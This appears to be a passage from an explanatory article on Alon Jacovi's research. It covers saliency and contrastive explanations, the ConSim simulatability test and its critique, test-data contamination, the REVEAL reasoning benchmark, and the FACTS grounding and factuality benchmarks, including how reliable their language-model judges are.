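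Jacovi and colleagues combined this with amnesic probing to see where a model that sorted biographies into 27 professions relied on gender. For each pair of professions, they divided the probability of the chosen one by the combined probability of both, before and after removing gender. The result changed most for "paralegal" over "attorney", by 0.804 out of a maximum of 1. The next largest change was 0.225, for "professor" over "teacher". In the data, 9% of paralegals were men, compared with 62% of attorneys. The model seems to use gender mostly to decide between professions whose biographies are otherwise similar, which an explanation of "paralegal" alone could easily miss.

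The size of this effect is much less certain. When they masked names and pronouns in the text instead, the share changed by only about 0.105. The biographies may contain other clues to gender, but repeated projection may also have removed more than gender, as it did with BERT.

The method covers only the model's last layer and one alternative at a time. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) extended the idea to models that choose the next word from a whole vocabulary. Deleting parts of the input and measuring the effect can take too much computation in these models, so the paper also used gradients to estimate each word's influence. Jacovi and colleagues cited social science research to argue that people find contrastive explanations easier to follow, but they did not test their own on readers.

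### How people read highlighted words

A *saliency explanation* marks each word of a text by how much it is said to have influenced the model's output, usually with darker shading for more influence. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) checked whether people misread these seemingly clear explanations.

They recruited 50 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each of them 150 sentences from online reviews. The participants believed that the shading came from a model that judged whether a review was positive. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was actually random, and longer words were no darker on average than short ones, so any tendency to rate longer words higher had to come from the readers.

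To separate the possible influences, Schuff and colleagues fitted an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, which treats each rating as the result of a sum:

f₁(shade) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + (the participant's own habits)

The method estimates the shape of each curve from the ratings instead of assuming a straight line. The last term accounts for people who rate everything high or low.

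Shade had by far the largest effect, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, possibly because longer words cover a larger coloured area, and then fell. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose slowly over the course of the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what mattered. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

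A German version with 25 people and a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order. A third study, with 60 people, used importance scores calculated from a real model and again found an effect of word length. It also tested two remedies. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, and adjusting the colours to counter the predicted errors removed the effect of order. Most of the other distortions remained.

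In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) studied how the shading of neighbouring words affects how important a word seems, such as a pale "York" next to a dark "New". They used the same kind of rating task and statistics with 150 sentences from Wikipedia, and analysed answers from 64 people who saw random shading and 36 who saw scores from a real model.

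With random shading, a moderately shaded word seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". If the two were unrelated, a darker neighbour made the word seem less important. With the real scores, however, the neighbour on the right had an effect within phrases instead, and its direction depended on how dark the rated word was. Neighbours seem to matter, but these two experiments don't give a rule for correcting the error. Jacovi and colleagues call the study only a "proof of existence".

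These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier argument that an accurate explanation can still mislead, since readers would make the same errors even if the scores were perfectly faithful. It is unclear how much harm the errors do, because the participants had no decision to make and nothing at stake, and the effects were small compared with that of shade.

### Language models in place of readers

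Removing information can show what a model uses, but not whether anyone would understand an explanation based on it. The saliency studies examine how people read an explanation without testing whether it helps them predict what the model will do. *Simulatability* is how well someone who has studied explanations of a model can predict its outputs on new texts. It depends on both the explanation and the reader, so a low score could come from a bad explanation or from a reader who ignored a good one.

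Comparing many methods this way would take a huge number of participants. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) instead used the language model GPT-4o-mini as the reader. They ran 24,560 combinations of model, dataset, explanation method and other settings for about $7.

They tested *concept-based explanations*, which describe what a model has detected in terms of broader ideas instead of single words. A concept here is a direction in the model's representations, and the reader sees it as a short list of words that activate it strongly. Each test had three phases:

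1. The reader gets a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each answer.
2. It usually also gets examples with the model's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicts the model's answers on new texts, with no explanations, because these could give the answer away.

The reader has to predict the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each representation only by adding concepts, came first. Sparse autoencoders, which learn many concepts but use only a few for each text, tied for second with independent component analysis. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, which pack the information into as few concepts as possible, came last, behind giving no explanation.

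To check the stand-in reader, Poché and colleagues tried two Gemini 1.5 models on a subset of the settings and got similar rankings, with the same method first. The scores also tended to be higher for methods that did well on existing measures of faithfulness and produced simpler explanations. But when the reader could see the names of the categories, explanations made no clear difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself. The team therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then helped. None of these checks involved people, and the team acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that human readers would produce a similar ranking.

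Poché, ConSim's first author, has since led a critique of the method, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), with Jourdan and other colleagues but not Jacovi. The paper reproduced the broad ranking with newer readers but found problems with both versions of the test.

With the real category names, a reader that saw no examples and no explanations still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The explained model was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a reader that classified every text correctly would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, the reader had to match at least 40% of the model's errors without having learned anything about the model. The quality of the explanation also did not always affect the score. For one set of biographies, singular value decomposition described the "dentist" category with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while a sparse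 autoencoder described it with "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both methods scored 0.712.

When the category names were hidden, an explanation could help readers just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues showed this by adding a fake method that gave each category's name as its only "concept", so the explanation for Class_0 was just "surgeon". It contained no information about how the model works, but it beat every real method because it revealed what the labels meant. Real explanations can reveal this too, which casts doubt on the original ranking, because explanations in *ConSim* clearly helped only when the names were hidden.

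The critique used fairly small models as readers, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. Explanations also helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend harder tasks, several readers, more test texts that the model gets wrong, and a fake method like theirs in every comparison. This would make the test harder to cheat, but only a comparison with human readers could show whether the ranking holds for people.

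## Benchmarks of reasoning and factual accuracy

Since 2023, most of Jacovi's papers have been about testing language models, especially whether they reason correctly and get facts right.

### Keeping test questions out of training data

Companies train language models on text that programs called crawlers copy from the web. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may have memorised them, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. This is data contamination. It can happen when a crawler copies the test from a website, or when a researcher sends the test to a company's model and the company later trains on what it received. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi and colleagues make three proposals:

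- Encrypt test data before putting it online, and publish the key next to it. Add a licence that forbids people to share altered copies, such as a decrypted one.
- Don't send test data to a company's model unless the company offers a way to keep it out of training.
- Avoid questions whose answers are already on the web. For example, a model that has to judge whether a product review is positive may have seen the page where the review appeared, star rating included. Release the source pages with the test so that others can check for this.

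The key can be published because the aim is to stop crawlers, not deliberate cheating. Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers also want clean tests and contaminate them by accident. A password-protected zip file is enough, but some crawlers automatically unpack ordinary ones. The usual defences take much more work, because someone has to run a leaderboard with hidden answers or write new questions, which are only safe until companies train their next models.

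The second proposal is harder to comply with, since a benchmark that leaves out the leading commercial models is of little use to most readers. The first offers less protection now that models can browse the web and run code, because a model could find the file during a test and decrypt it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites existing work on this general kind of problem, called *search-time* contamination, alongside the 2023 paper.

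Jacovi and colleagues also suggested a public database of known cases, and he helped to start one at a 2024 workshop. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes its first 566 entries, from 23 contributors. The abstract gives 91 contaminated sources, but the body lists 42 sources (training collections or models) and 91 test datasets. It also lists 432 findings of contamination and 144 of none, which total 576 rather than 566. Any amount above zero counted as contamination, and contributors chose what to report. The database therefore shows that popular tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were contaminated, but not how much this raised any model's score.

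### Checking a model's reasoning

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which a test of final answers won't detect. REVEAL, the 2024 benchmark for programs that check step-by-step reasoning, therefore has labels for every step. Five people answered these questions about each one:

1. Is the step relevant to the question?
2. Does it introduce a fact, draw an inference, or both?
3. If it introduces a fact, do paragraphs from Wikipedia support it fully, support it partly, contradict it or leave it unsupported?
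4. If it draws an inference, does this follow from the earlier steps, assuming that their facts are true?

An example from a trial round asks, "Would a black widow have use for peaches?" The model answered yes:

| Step | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A black widow is a spider. | Fact | No error |
| Peaches are a fruit. | Fact | No error |
| Thus, a black widow would have use for peaches. | Inference | Logical error |
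| So the answer is yes. | Inference | No label, because it follows a faulty inference |

A model can also make a factual error without making a logical one, for example if it gives the wrong population for Texas and validly infers from it that Texas has more people than California.

Jacovi and colleagues collected 1,002 answers from GPT-3 and two Google models. Only 200 were correct at every step. About 77% had a step that the Wikipedia paragraphs used as evidence didn't fully support, and 18.5% had a faulty inference. The 77% figure overstates the errors, because 21 of the 40 unsupported steps the team checked were true.

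They then tested automatic checkers. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts, so a checker can't do well just by approving everything.

| Checker | Facts | Inferences | Whole answer, one verdict | Whole answer, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
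| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 | – | – |

The models that wrote the answers mostly made factual errors, but the checkers had more trouble with logic. The four general language models used as checkers tended to approve bad inferences, and all of them did better when they checked each step separately. Even these scores may overstate the checkers' accuracy, because the team had set aside the 18% of answers on which people disagreed most. The models are also long out of date. REVEAL tests only whether the written reasoning is correct, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

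*CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) contains 733 claims about longer and more technical documents, such as financial tables and legal contracts. Many of the false claims are wrong answers that models had given, which makes them hard for other models to spot. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a macro-F1 of 68.9, compared with 50 for guessing.

### Search engines and calculators

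In the 342 experiments that Jacovi and colleagues ran on four models in 2023, giving a model a search engine or calculator mostly didn't improve its answers. The method with the best average score used no tools in ten of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

Earlier studies had found larger gains, partly because they compared tools with weak alternatives. Some, for instance, had made the model without tools follow a format designed for tools. Jacovi and colleagues also let it reason in other ways. Tools didn't help more on questions about obscure people or large numbers, and they made prompts five to ten times as long. Most errors in a sample of 50 happened because the model gave the tool the wrong input, which caused about 60% of the errors with search and 80% of those with the calculator. The IBM team had also trained its networks to choose the right input in 2018.

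This result is now out of date. Developers have since built models to use search, and in December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions in FACTS Search correctly, averaging 3.4 searches per question. The benchmark excludes every question that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer without searching, so searching probably accounts for much of the score.

Web pages found through search can disagree. One page may name a company's current chief executive and another the previous one, so an answer can match one source and still be wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), another paper Jacovi worked on, is about how models can detect and handle such conflicts. Human annotators helped to build its dataset, CONFLICTS.

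### FACTS Grounding

The first FACTS benchmark, launched in December 2024 and described in a paper the following month, avoids this problem by supplying one document and telling the model to use nothing else. It measures grounding, or whether the document supports every claim in the response. Its 860 public and 859 private prompts each combine an instruction, a document and a request, such as to summarize a study on pregnancy complications in women over 40. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and run up to 32,000. People wrote the requests, and the team left out any that needed creative writing, mathematics or expert knowledge.

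Checking thousands of long responses by hand would be slow, so Jacovi and colleagues used three language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judges. A judge fails the whole response if it finds a single unsupported claim.

That rule favors responses that contain little information. For example, if asked why a company's revenue fell, a model could answer that the company faced challenges, which is grounded but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether each response addresses the request, and a response counts as inaccurate if all three agree that it doesn't.

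Gemini 1.5 Flash shows the effect. These are the percentages of its responses that each judge passed:

| Prompts | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, before disqualification | 91.4 | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Private, before disqualification | 90.7 | 80.7 | 85.1 |
| Public, after disqualification | 88.1 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Private, after disqualification | 87.3 | 77.9 | 82.3 |

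The first two rows average 85.8, which put the model first, but the last two average 82.9. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental fell less, from 85.6 to 83.6, and took first place. Each final score has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the gap is too small to show reliably which model was better.

The paper credits Jacovi and four others with designing the experiments and running all the reported ones. Five other people managed the project.

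### The FACTS Leaderboard

A model that sticks to a document may still have a poor memory for facts. Google DeepMind (2025) launched a broader set of tests in December 2025, and Jacovi was one of 15 people credited with benchmark design. It has four parts:

- **Grounding** keeps the earlier prompts but has new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.
- **Multimodal** has about 1,500 questions about images. For each one, people listed the facts that a good answer needs. A response has to cover the essential ones and contradict nothing.
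- **Parametric** has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The team kept only questions that five freely downloadable models had all got wrong.
- **Search** has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model uses the same search engine.

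The overall score is a plain average. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was (69.0 + 46.1 + 76.4 + 83.8) / 4 = 68.8, the highest of the 15 models at launch. Some of the other launch results were:

| Model | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
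| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The average can obscure weaknesses on individual tests. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was worse at grounding than its predecessor. The scoring also gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. On Parametric, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.0% and GPT-5 scored 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 was wrong about 31% of the time and o3 about 41%. Many users would prefer GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues also publish accuracy on attempted questions, but it doesn't count towards the overall score.

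By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.56% and Parametric with 78.93%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. Doroshenko also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro led Multimodal with 46.86%, almost exactly its launch score. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which Martindale (2026) covers in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*.

### How far to trust the scores

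Unlike the *ConSim* team, the FACTS team compared its language models' verdicts with people's, but the agreement was only moderate. On 402 responses people had rated, the three original judge models reached a macro-F1 of about 70. They accepted 32% to 56% of the ungrounded responses and rejected 5% to 17% of the grounded ones.

Errors like these make models look more alike than they are. If p is the true share of grounded responses, a the share of grounded responses that a judge passes, and b the share of ungrounded ones it passes, then

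measured score = a × p + b × (1 − p)

As a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 94.8% of grounded responses and 56.5% of ungrounded ones. If it makes errors at the same rates for two models, one with 90% grounded responses would score 91.0 and one with 80% would score 87.1, so a real gap of ten points shrinks to about four. Using several judges doesn't solve this, because all three judges passed many ungrounded responses.

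The team chose the judges' instructions by testing them against human ratings, and later replaced the judges. On a new set of 320 responses, the two new judges scored about 65, while the old ones, using one of the original prompts, scored between 53 and 60. The new judges still made many errors.

In the first version, judges also rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Jacovi and colleagues offset this by using judges from three companies, which worked reasonably well because every model they tested came from one of the three. The new Grounding judges come only from Google and OpenAI. If the preference is still about three points and extends to a company's other models, Google and OpenAI models would gain roughly a point and a half over Claude and Grok. That would matter for close rankings, but it is much less than the seven-point gap between Gemini 3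 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

Parametric and Search each use a single Gemini model as the judge. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues also tried a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same. Self-preference should matter less in these two parts because the judge only compares a short answer with a known correct one.

A more general worry is that Google is ranking its own models, which took the top three places in the first version and the top two at the launch of the second. The team's safeguards are private prompts, outside submissions and evaluation by Kaggle. These make it harder for other companies to cheat, but they don't make the test independent, since Google owns Kaggle. Outside people wrote the prompts, but the team instructed them and decided which prompts to keep. There is no sign that the team chose questions to favour Gemini. Some choices put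 Gemini at a disadvantage, such as removing Search questions that Gemini models could already answer.

Google's models don't lead all of the company's own tests, either. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a Google DeepMind test of reliability on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that a rival's model leads it with 92.4%. Outside evaluation would be more conclusive. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a public benchmark that others will be able to audit, described in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

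The documents in FACTS Grounding came from the web, so models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, even if the documents aren't. They also argue that the test measures whether a model keeps to the document, even where the document conflicts with what the model learned in training, and that no leading model has a special advantage, because all of them trained on large amounts of web text. The first two arguments are convincing. The third is weaker, because companies don't train on the same pages.

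The public prompts have been online since December 2024 and the second version reuses them, so the risk that models have trained on them has grown. A model that had trained on them should do better on the public half than on the private one. At launch, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about the same on both. The private half also carries some risk, because Kaggle has to send its prompts to a commercial model to test it, and their secrecy then depends on the company not training on them. This risk motivated Jacovi's second proposal in 2023.
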